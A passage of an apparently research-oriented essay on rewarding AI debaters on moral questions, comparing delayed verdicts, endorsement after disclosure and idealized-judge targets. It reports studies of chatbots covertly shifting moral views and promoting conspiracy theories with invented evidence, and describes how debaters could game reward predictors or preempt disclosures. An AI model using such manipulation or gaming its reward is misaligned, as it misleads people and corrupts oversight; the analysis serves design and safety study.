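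Moral judgments provide a more direct test. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if they had rated the act above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Among those who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the group pushed toward leniency had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 after the discussion and was 6.8 at the follow-up. In the group pushed toward strictness, it had risen from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of cases discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

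The study is small, with only 26people contributing to the strict comparison. Both shifts were toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, although the researchers report that further checks ruled out that explanation. If the result holds, it weakens the case for delayed judging, because the chatbot chose its side by a mechanical rule, without regard to which view was better, and both kinds of change still lasted. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably did not notice its influence.

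Beneficial changes can be just as durable. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system raised people's scores for intellectual humility, with no detectable decline after 14 days. A belief can last because the reasons for it are good, because nobody has challenged it since, or because the judge has got used to it.

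The reverse error is just as likely. The kidney judge may have slipped back to 0.45 because they thought of a good objection, forgot what Debater A had said, or spent three weeks among friends who find organ sales repulsive. To separate forgetting from reconsideration, designers can ask the judge to restate each side's main argument before giving the second verdict, or let the judge reread the transcript, though rereading exposes the judge to the same rhetoric again.

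### Whether several judges are better than one

The best evidence on groups comes from the 2026 experiments in which Carro and colleagues tested debate on factual questions. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. In one of these, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of those judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy slipped from 51% to 49%.

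In one experiment that resembled a repeated question, the researchers asked judges about a different claim on the same topic as the one debated. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as when they answered the original question. That suggests they had learned something general, although with 89 people the result was not significantly better than chance.

To study voting, the researchers later formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate but had never met, and took each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges. Weighting made little difference after the debate, with 47 groups correct instead of 45.

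The gain from voting is about what arithmetic predicts. If each of three judges is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Roughly 59% of the individual judges in the pooled experiments were right after the debate, which gives a majority vote 63% accuracy. But voting lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong. If only 41% were right, the majority would be right 37% of the time. On a moral question, nobody can check which case applies. If nearly all available judges share a prejudice, adding more of them only makes the prejudiced verdict more likely.

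Weighting votes by confidence raises a similar problem. Among the people who judged the claim they had read about, those who reported confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But a judge may be certain about organ sales because of good reasons, strong disgust or a forceful debater. The consultancy result shows that persuasion can raise confidence without improving judgment. Under weighted voting, a debater would gain by making its supporters more certain, even without winning anyone over.

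Discussion did not improve accuracy in one experiment where groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Adding two AI systems to the conversation did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Discussion can also lead judges to abandon a correct answer. Carro and colleagues tracked this only in panels of AI judges, not in the human groups, and gave each AI judge true or false background beliefs. In panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges with true beliefs abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges with false beliefs adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Those with true beliefs had reported higher confidence, so a lack of confidence doesn't explain why they gave way more often. Minority judges switched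 much more often when the panel was required to agree. Over half of them changed their answer, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Mixed panels of seven judges, made up of different models with different demographic profiles, did better. Minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The pattern was similar but less certain with three judges. People may not behave like these models, but the results give designers reason to choose varied judges, record each verdict before any discussion and avoid requiring consensus.

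A ten-minute chat may be a poor test of what deliberation can do. In deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the survey again. At America in One Room, a 2019 event with about 500 American voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on a majority of the proposals that had divided them most. This shows that long, structured discussion can change opinions without polarizing people, but the new opinions weren't necessarily better. The organizers' choice of briefing material and experts could also influence the outcome, much as a debater's choice of evidence can.

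### Predicting the later verdict

Waiting weeks for each verdict makes training harder, because training requires many verdicts and the model may already have changed by the time they arrive. Judges also drop out, and those who come back may not be typical. Of the 82 people Boerstler and colleagues recruited for their larger study, 29 completed every question. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people, of whom 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five.

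One remedy is to collect a few slow verdicts and train a model to predict the rest. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues made an early attempt in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They asked more than 800 people to judge whether political statements were true or to compare two quantities, such as the weight of a blue whale and 50,000 kilograms. For each political statement, participants gave a probability within 30 seconds and could then revise it twice, with up to six minutes for the last revision. The aim was to use many fast answers to learn when a slow answer would differ.

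Predicting the slow answers did not work well. They were only slightly better than the fast ones, and differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise. On the political statements, the best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.137 for guessing 50% every time. More promisingly, the error rose only to 0.127 when the researchers hid 97% of the slow answers. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea and that future tasks should require more thought.

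Language models have since made such predictors much more capable, but designers could misuse them. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. They had a persuasive model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. Across the study, the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce factual accuracy. The predictor estimated immediate changes in belief, but one that estimated lasting changes would work just as well for choosing replies whose effects last.

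Prediction is also weakest for judges who change their minds, and delayed judging is meant to catch those changes. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants' choices, the error rate was up to 16 points higher for people whose answers and priorities shifted over time than for people whose answers and priorities stayed stable.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids the wait differently. A model simulates what happens after a person follows the AI's advice, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback. A shopping assistant that invents a product feature may please a customer at the time of sale, but not after the customer discovers that the feature is missing. In their experiments, training on this feedback gave better results than training on immediate feedback. A simulation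 of the kidney market could show the judge how many transplants took place and what happened to the sellers' health. If the simulation was accurate, that would help correct a false forecast, but the judge would still have to decide whether the sales were fair.

### Influencing one's own future score

A delayed reward encourages debaters to influence judges in lasting ways, whether or not the judges understand the issue. A memorable slogan can beat a careful argument that judges forget. Debater A might tell a vivid story about one dying patient. It might also invite the judge to tell a friend how they voted, since people are often reluctant to abandon a position they have taken in public.

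Debaters can also interfere with the later judgment. Debater B might warn the judge that anyone who defends the market over the next few weeks is probably speaking for the organ trade. A judge who believed this would dismiss those defenses without considering them, so the verdict would last. Preparing a judge for an objection is normally good practice, but it becomes a trick when the debater gives the judge a reason to ignore the objection instead of answering it.

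If a model predicts the later verdict, a debater may be able to raise its score by changing the prediction without changing the verdict. Suppose the predictor has learned that judges who write long, thoughtful comments tend to keep their views. A debater could then raise its score by prompting judges to write more, even if their views were no firmer. Designers can limit this by asking a random sample of judges for their later verdicts and retraining the predictor when it is wrong, though this brings back some of the delay.

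Designers can bar debaters from contacting the judge before the second verdict and remove requests such as "tell a friend" from the transcript. They can also keep the date and wording of the second question secret, so that debaters cannot prepare the judge for it. Barring contact is harder if the judge uses the same company's chatbot every day. The eight-week covert campaign by Velez and colleagues had very little effect, which is some reassurance, but its chatbot had not been trained on delayed verdicts.

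None of these precautions deals with a bad argument that lasts because nobody answers it, so the judge also needs to hear fresh counterarguments before the second verdict. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) offers some evidence that this can work. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards disabled first argued people into believing conspiracy theories. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another copy of it rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

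That overshoot is a warning, because the correction was also an attempt to persuade. If the kidney judge heard new objections only to Debater A's case, Debater B would gain from them even if A had argued well. Both sides should therefore face new objections of similar length, from a system whose reward does not depend on the verdict. Objections to a value judgment may also have less effect than the rebuttal of a false claim. But a judge who stays at 0.60 after hearing a good new argument against each side gives better evidence of a considered view than one who stays there after three weeks without new arguments, and the designer could collect that evidence the next day.

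## Rewarding only the changes of mind that the judge endorses

A judge can keep a new view through weeks of fresh objections even if the debate changed their mind in a way they would reject if they knew about it. In the endorsement test, the judge reads a full and accurate account of how the debate changed their view, then decides whether they still accept the change. The debater keeps the reward only for the part of the change that the judge accepts.

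Asking whether the judge likes the new view is a much weaker test, because most people approve of what they currently believe, however they came to believe it. A judge can also endorse a change of mind while disliking the new view. For example, a judge who finds organ sales repellent might conclude, with regret, that banning them leads to too many deaths, and find nothing wrong with the arguments that led to that conclusion. Nor does a change's persistence show that the judge would endorse it. Teng and colleagues' chatbot produced lasting changes even though participants had probably not noticed its influence.

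### Philosophical sources

The test draws on a long argument about what makes a desire or belief a person's own. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people have desires about their desires. His example, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, is an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The addict can therefore say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own when a higher-order desire supports it. Similarly, a judge might report a credence of 0.60 and, on reflection, wish that the debate had not changed their view.

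The weakness of this account is that whatever instilled the desire may also have instilled the approval of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics add that if approval needs checking, so does the approval of that approval, and so on without end.

John Christman tried to avoid this problem by looking at the desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance. Third, the reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. In a debate, "would not have resisted" is usually the part of the first condition that applies, since a judge who is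 following an argument about kidneys seldom watches their own mind change. The other two conditions rule out endorsement from a judge who is exhausted, frightened or unwilling to admit a mistake. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, uses "desire" broadly enough to include values, but leaves open whether the account also works for beliefs, which moral verdicts usually involve along with values.

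Political philosophers have asked a similar question about beliefs that serve the powerful. Raymond Geuss called a belief "reflectively unacceptable" if the people who hold it would give it up after proper reflection. Bernard Williams held that accepting a justification for power does not count if that same power produced the acceptance. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets this as a rule against circular reasoning, in which subjects trust their rulers only because the rulers taught them to.

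In Williams's version, someone loses their reason for accepting a moral claim only when they learn that another person's power is the *sole* reason they accept it. A judge who learns that a clever story moved them may still have other good reasons for the view. It is also not obvious why a bad origin should count against a belief at all, and *Ideal Speech*, a London Review of Books review of Geuss's book, calls this part of the theory opaque. The endorsement test does not require a general answer, because the judge decides whether the origin matters in the case at hand.

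### Persuasion and manipulation

Explaining how a debate changed someone's view requires terms for the different ways this can happen. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which relies on deception. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as a broader category that includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion changes beliefs, preferences or behavior by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation changes them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

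El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation can wrong a person even when the outcome is good, because it fails to respect their ability to reason. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm, as when good nutritional advice leads someone to serve a meal to a child with an allergy nobody knew about. The endorsement test concerns the process. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

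Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups their theories by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Alan Strudler's suggestion fits the endorsement test almost exactly. He counts it as manipulation when a chain of events changes someone's behavior "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Disclosing the chain should therefore remove its influence.

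Pressure is different, because the target usually knows about it. If Debater B says that only someone with no feeling for the poor could support a kidney market, the judge can see the guilt trip and may still give in. Pointing it out afterwards tells the judge nothing new. The test can still work, but only if the judge feels freer to resist once the debate is over.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine manipulation that no designer intended. They consider four factors: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Any reward that depends on the judge's verdict creates the incentive, though a system may not act on it. Intent is hard to establish without understanding how the model works internally. Harm is also hard to establish, because people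 change their minds without being manipulated, and often for the better, so a designer can't treat every change in the judge's view as harmful. The endorsement test focuses on covertness and largely leaves the judge to decide whether a change was harmful.

### Turning the test into a procedure

The designer first records the judge's credence before the debate (p₀) and just after it (p₁). The judge then reads an account of the techniques each debater used. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, and a designer could use something similar here. The debaters should not write this account, since each would describe the other's methods in the worst light.

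The account also has to cover how the debater chose its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues' model, for example, picked its replies by their predicted effect, so the unused replies and their scores would have made a useful record. Showing the judge the version that the debater would otherwise have sent is more informative than warning that the system selected its arguments for their effect on similar people. The warning alone is not enough. Training on verdicts selects for persuasive statements in general, so the warning would be true of every debate and judges would soon learn to ignore it.

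Next, the judge considers whether the same technique would have carried the opposite conclusion. A technique that works equally well on either side gives the judge little reason to prefer one of them. The judge then reports a fresh credence, p₂. Writing L(p) for the log-odds of p, the reward when the judge has moved toward Debater A is

r_A = max(0, min(L(p₁), L(p₂)) − L(p₀)), and r_B = −r_A.

Debater A earns the smaller of the two shifts, or nothing if the judge falls back to the starting point or below it. If the judge has moved toward Debater B, the same formula applies with the roles reversed.

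Suppose that in the kidney case Debater A used its last turn to tell a story about a father who spent five years on dialysis and died a week before a donor was found. The judge, who has two children, went from a credence of 0.30 to 0.60. According to the disclosure, the story is true, and the debater chose it over eleven others it had drafted because a model predicted that it would have the largest effect on parents. The disclosure also gives the average final credence of other judges who read the debate without the story, which was 0.47.

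Debater B could have used the same technique, with a story about a mother who sold a kidney to clear a debt, became too ill to work and was back in debt within a year. The judge admits that this story would have moved them about as far in the other direction. But they also say they had never thought about what years of waiting are like for a patient, and are glad Debater A's story made them do so. They settle on 0.50. Debater A's reward falls from 1.25 to 0.85, so about two-thirds of the shift remains.

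A rule against emotional appeals would have wrongly excluded the whole story. As El-Sayed and colleagues point out, good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. Asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions is an emotional appeal, but few would call it manipulative. Carroll and colleagues note that one broad definition of manipulation might wrongly label a story harmful just because it plays on emotions. The judge in this example could separate what the story had taught them from the effect of its having been chosen for a parent, and a general rule could hardly do that.

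### What people endorse before and after a correction

The best evidence on whether disclosure matters comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the retitled July revision of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. It covers four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated its truth from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI system instructed to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the system to invent evidence in all but the third experiment.

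| AI system | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, yet most of the systems moved people toward them about as easily as away from them. Their technique, a confident stream of apparent facts, plainly works for opposite conclusions. Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. GPT-5.2, which is missing from the table, mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against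 them instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

The participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first experiment, people rated the system that argued for the conspiracy theory as having stronger arguments (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and as a better source of new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more (0.52 against 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). They saw no difference in bias. The second experiment had similar results, although the difference in trust was less certain. Costello and colleagues suggest that this system was rated higher because claims in favor of a conspiracy are more surprising, and because people had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so the system that argued against them challenged their judgment.

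If a designer had asked these people right after the conversation whether they endorsed their changes of mind, the misleading system would probably have scored at least as well as the accurate one. Approval given before the disclosure measures how the conversation felt, and a debater trained on it would learn to be agreeable and surprising.

The correction was a disclosure followed by a rebuttal of each false claim. In the second experiment, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government controls behavior by spraying chemicals from aircraft had risen from 49 to 99, and it fell to 10 after the correction.

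That participant shows why the formula has a floor at zero. If the reward compared only the first and final credences, an opponent who had said nothing would receive 2.16 for a change that the correction caused. The upper limit has a similar purpose, though it can be unfair to Debater A if B's tricks had kept the judge from moving further.

A correction would be useless as a test if it lowered belief after every conversation. The fourth experiment is therefore the most informative, because people in both groups received the correction. The correction reversed the effect of arguments for the theories but preserved the effect of arguments against them. An endorsement test needs to remove the changes of mind that depended on deception and leave the others in place, as this correction did.

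However, GPT-4o delivered every correction and may simply have favored the accepted account of events in both groups, which would also explain the results. This would push people toward the truth on factual questions but toward GPT-4o's opinion on kidney markets, and nobody could tell the difference. Costello and colleagues also combined disclosure with rebuttal, so their results don't show what disclosure achieves alone. They never asked participants whether they accepted the way their minds had changed, so the endorsement test still needs an experiment.

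Such an experiment should include a control group of judges who read an accurate account of a fair debate. Almost any argument sounds sinister when described clinically. For example, "the speaker selected an example that you would find hard to dismiss" is true of every good teacher. If judges in the control group also return to their old views, the disclosure is making them distrust argument in general.

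### When the new view endorses itself

A debate can change the standards by which the judge assesses it. Suppose that Debater B persuades the judge that disgust is a reliable guide to moral truth, and then describes the removal of a kidney in revolting detail. When the judge learns from the disclosure that B was trying to disgust them, they reply that this is fine, since disgust is a reliable guide. Christman raises this problem for a proposal by Robert Young that is very close to the endorsement test. On Young's proposal, people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning what produced it. Christman objects that strong enough conditioning could produce this identification as well as the desire, even in someone who knows the source.

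The most practical reply is to have judges assess the methods of persuasion before they know the topic. A few weeks before the debate, the designer gives them short descriptions that leave out the topic: a true story about one person, chosen for its effect on readers like them; a physical description meant to provoke disgust; a list of statistics too long to check in the time available. The judges say which of these they would be content to be persuaded by. If the kidney judge had rejected appeals to disgust, their later endorsement of one should count for little.

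This avoids the circularity that worried Williams. In his example, instructors have taught people that the system is just, and those people begin to ask whether they have any independent way to assess the instructors' authority. A standard that the judge set before the debate is independent of the debaters, though not of the judge's upbringing. Someone could still ask where that standard came from, so the philosophers' regress remains, but the reward only has to exclude the influence of the debate it scores.

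Rewarding only the changes of mind that the judge endorses creates a bias toward the judge's old standards. In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan examines Williams's view that a change in outlook is vindicated only if both those who hold the old view and those who hold the new one have reason to see the change as an improvement. Williams thought the shift from aristocratic hierarchy to liberal equality failed this condition, because the two sides shared too little for either to win an argument. Srinivasan contrasts this with the shift from a liberalism that supported empire to one that opposed it, which both sides could have reason to call progress.

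Most changes of mind in a single debate are surely more like the second example. The kidney judge has much the same values at 0.60 as at 0.30 and can usually explain the change in terms they would have accepted that morning. But an argument that rightly changed the judge's idea of what counts as a good reason would lose its reward. The designer can make this less likely by asking the judge to explain any conflict with their earlier standards, rather than automatically withholding the reward.

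When judges approve methods in advance, the descriptions they see must also say what each method will be used for. A story about one patient is poor evidence of how many transplants an organ market would produce, but quite good evidence of what waiting for a transplant is like. Without this information, judges will approve or reject a method outright even though it is sound for one purpose and misleading for another.

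### What judges cannot see, and what debaters can defend

Even an honest judge may be wrong about why they changed their mind. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, worries that political theories require more self-knowledge and reflective endorsement from citizens than most people ever achieve, and the endorsement test requires something similar. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand how a system influenced them, and that asking whether it changed them in a particular way can prompt them to say yes.

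So the designer should not rely on the judge to discover the causes. In the kidney example, the comparison with judges who never read the story gave an estimate of its effect, and the judge only had to decide whether that much influence was acceptable. But the estimate is an average, and this judge may have responded differently from the others. Removing one passage at a time also requires many judges, which probably limits the method to a sample of debates. The same kind of comparison can replace the judge's guess about the opposite conclusion. The designer can have a system use the technique for the other side, in front of other judges, and measure the effect.

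A capable debater will also learn to prepare the judge for the disclosure. Debater A might end its story by saying, "Someone will tell you that I chose this man's death to move you. I did, because people ought to be moved by it." This could be a sincere and fairly good argument, or it could be a way of making the disclosure useless. A might add that nobody can object to this example because every speaker has to choose one, but having to choose an example doesn't justify every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on manipulation responds to a similar defense with the example of a packed train, where some jostling is inevitable but a passenger still shouldn't use the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

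Designers can forbid debaters to mention the disclosure, but a general defense of storytelling would be hard to exclude and might be relevant to the question. Advance judgments about methods help again, because the judge sets the standard before the debater can argue about it. The disclosure can also include the debater's defense of its own methods, with a note that the system receives more reward if the judge accepts that defense.

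Over many debates, training will favor whatever techniques judges still endorse after disclosure. Some of these will be good arguments. Others will be misleading techniques that people approve of in principle and do not recognize as misleading. The most worrying of these is the selective use of true facts. In each of their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. In these conversations, systems arguing for conspiracy theories still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. Checking these conversations claim by claim would have turned up little to disclose, and most judges would be happy to learn that accurate facts had changed their mind.

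The account therefore has to include what the debater left out. The opponent is well placed to list these omissions, provided someone neutral checks the list. But disclosure does not protect the judge from a bad argument made openly. Debater A could tell its true story, admit why it chose that story, and conclude that any market which saves such patients must be permissible. A judge who misses the gap in that reasoning will sincerely endorse the change, and A will receive the full reward.

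## Rewarding what an idealized judge would conclude

A judge can sincerely endorse a badly reasoned change of mind. A designer might therefore reward debaters for moving the judge toward the verdict of an idealized judge, rather than rely on the judge's actual opinion. The idealized judge is a hypothetical person with more information, better reasoning and fewer distorting influences, either an improved version of the real judge or an improved observer not based on any particular person.

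Let p* be the idealized judge's credence in Debater A's answer. With L(p) for log-odds, and p₀ and p₁ for the real judge's credences before and after the debate, one version of the reward is

r_A = d × (|L(p*) − L(p₀)| − |L(p*) − L(p₁)|), and r_B = −r_A,

where d is 1 if the judge moved toward Debater A's answer and −1 if the judge moved toward Debater B's. The part in brackets is the distance by which the judge came closer to p*, and it is negative if the judge ended up further away.

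The judge in the kidney example moved from 0.30 to 0.60. If p*, the idealized judge's probability, is 0.75, Debater A gets credit for the whole shift, which is 1.25 in log-odds. If p* is 0.50, A pushed the judge past the target and gets 0.44. If p* is 0.20, A loses 1.25. A breaks even when p* is about 0.445, so the designer has to know whether p* is above or below that figure.

### Who the idealized judge is

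John Stuart Mill proposed an early version of the idea, in which an option is better for someone if, fully acquainted with both it and the alternative, they prefer it for its own sake, moral considerations aside. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton among the many philosophers who later endorsed or refined this test.

Roderick Firth applied a similar idea to right and wrong. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), he argued that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to an entry on the theory published by EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly picture everything involved, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because the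 definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

Richard Brandt started from a real person's desires and asked which of them would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the term refers to a process, not an actual school of therapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may influence the person through prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or induced moods such as relaxation. Desires that would survive or arise from this process are rational, and those that would disappear are irrational.

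AI debate breaks at least one of these rules, since Debater B can hardly argue against the market without calling something unfair. Brandt's test also has the odd result, which he accepted, that a desire counts as rational if someone learned it so early that no fact can weaken it. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater's craving would then be rational even if the eater fully understood the danger. Similarly, a judge in the kidney debate would pass the test with a childhood horror of surgery on healthy people that no fact could weaken.

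Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want them to pursue in their actual situation. This can differ from what the informed version would want for itself. For example, an informed judge would not need another article about transplant waiting lists, but would probably want the real judge to read one.

David Lewis asked for imagination instead of complete knowledge. He held that something is valuable if people would want to desire it once they had imagined it as fully and accurately as possible. Michael Smith asked what a person would want if they were fully informed and fully rational, and he expected all fully rational people to end up agreeing. Bernard Williams set the least demanding standard, requiring only that the deliberator have no false beliefs, such as a man's belief that the petrol he is about to drink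 is gin.

Apart from Firth, these philosophers mostly asked what is good for a person or what that person has reason to do. A designer who borrows their accounts has to apply them to a verdict on a public question, where the judge's own interests are at most a small part of what is at stake.

### One judge's ideal or everyone's

Firth's theory gives every judge the same p*, because its ideal observer isn't based on any particular person. Brandt and Railton idealize a particular person, so p* can differ between judges. Smith also idealizes a particular person, but if he is right that idealized people would agree, p* is still the same for every judge.

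Suppose the kidney judge grew up in a family that saw organ donation as a gift, and would still see it that way after learning every relevant fact. This judge's idealized credence in permitting the market might be 0.40. Firth's observer has no attachment to the family's view and might settle on 0.70. For the same transcript and the same change of mind, Debater A would lose 0.37 if the designer used the judge's idealized credence and gain 1.25 if the designer used the observer's.

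Idealizing the judge respects the judge's own values. According to Sobel, Railton wanted to avoid an account of a person's good that the person would find "intolerably alienating", and a judge who learns that the score depended on a stranger's values might well feel alienated. But the judge may have cruel values that no amount of information would change, and debaters would then earn reward for serving them.

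Idealizing an observer avoids this but gives the designers more control, because they have to say how a "normal" person would react and how calm a dispassionate one would be about a man dying on dialysis. The observer also gives two people something to disagree about, and *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this ground. If one person calls the kidney market right and another calls it wrong, they are making conflicting claims about how the same observer would react. If each claim were only about the speaker's own idealized self, both could be true.

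### Whether one mind could know enough

Full information includes things people can learn only by living through them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that no single person could know and compare everything such an account requires. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern reconstructs the argument as a choice between two ways of gaining this knowledge.

If the idealized person lived through each option in turn and remembered them all, earlier experiences would change later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a particular first kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. If the idealized person instead forgot each experience before starting the next, they would judge each option without knowing the others, and their judgments might conflict, with no obvious way to combine them.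 In 1995, Connie Rosati raised related doubts about whether the idea of a fully informed person is coherent.

The idealized kidney judge would need to know what five years of dialysis are like, and also what it is like to sell a kidney to clear a debt without ever having thought about the patients who need one. Nobody who has been through dialysis could have the seller's experience afterwards.

Gwern rejects the premise that the idealized person must never make a mistake, since no reasoner could meet that standard under any ethical theory. The essay also includes a reply from Stephen Campbell, who suggested comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, as people do when they compare ice cream flavors. In another reply, Anton Tupa argued that a judge can learn enough facts about a life to assess it without adopting the point of view of the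 person living it.

These replies work better for a debate than for a general theory of well-being. A designer only has to find out whether a more accurate idea of dialysis and of organ selling would raise or lower the judge's credence in permitting the market, which doesn't require ranking every possible life. Better information remains a sensible aim even if complete information is impossible. But the replies are imprecise, and the reward can't be calculated without an exact p*.

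### How the route can change the verdict

Even a judge with unlimited capacity has to receive the facts in some form. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, pointed out that the same fact can be represented in different ways, which may move a person differently. The risk to kidney sellers can appear in a table of complication rates, a film of an operation or a letter from a seller who regrets the sale. All three could be accurate and vivid, so Brandt's instruction to present the facts "in an ideally vivid way" doesn't settle which to use, and the three might lead to different verdicts.

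Don Loeb added that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that a person's judgments might keep changing as they learned more. If the designer limited the information to current scientific knowledge, p* would depend on the date.

The order in which people reflect on their values can also affect their conclusions, even if they end up with the same facts. People sometimes give up a conviction along the way, and this changes how they take whatever comes next. The order would not matter for a judge who only updated by Bayes's rule, because multiplying the odds by the same numbers gives the same result in any order.

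In a small invented model, a judge starts with two convictions. The first is that paying people for dangerous work is acceptable, and it has a strength of 6. The second is that buying a kidney from a poor person is unfair, and it has a strength of 5. When the judge notices that two convictions conflict, they drop the weaker one. Hearing from a seller who regrets the sale adds 2 to the second conviction's strength if the judge still holds it.

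If Debater A points out the conflict first, the judge compares 6 with 5 and drops the conviction that the sale is unfair. The judge then sees the seller's story as a reason for better regulation. If the judge hears the seller's story first, the conviction that the sale is unfair rises to 7, so when the conflict comes up, the judge gives up their approval of paid dangerous work instead and opposes the market. Either way, the judge ends up consistent and knows the same facts, but the two verdicts are opposite.

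A designer could let the judge take both routes and then reconsider, but someone would have to decide how to weigh the two results. It may be more reasonable to accept that some questions have a range of ideal verdicts. The criterion can still be useful, just as the word "bald" is useful although nobody can say exactly how many hairs it allows. If every reasonable way of presenting and ordering the facts puts the kidney judge above 0.445, the designer knows that Debater A deserves some reward. If the range runs from 0.35 to 0.70, the designer can't tell from the criterion which debater deserves it.

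### Why anyone should idealize

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why an idealized response should have more authority than an actual one. He compares idealizing a response to charging a watch's battery. People who want to know the time have good reason to charge the battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and nobody would have a reason to charge the battery.

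The same reasoning leaves the idealizer with a dilemma. If there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, better conditions help a person find them, but those truths are what make the person's verdict correct. If there are no such truths and people's responses make things good, there seems to be as much reason to rely on their actual responses as on the ones they would have under better conditions. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize simply because actual responses give implausible results.

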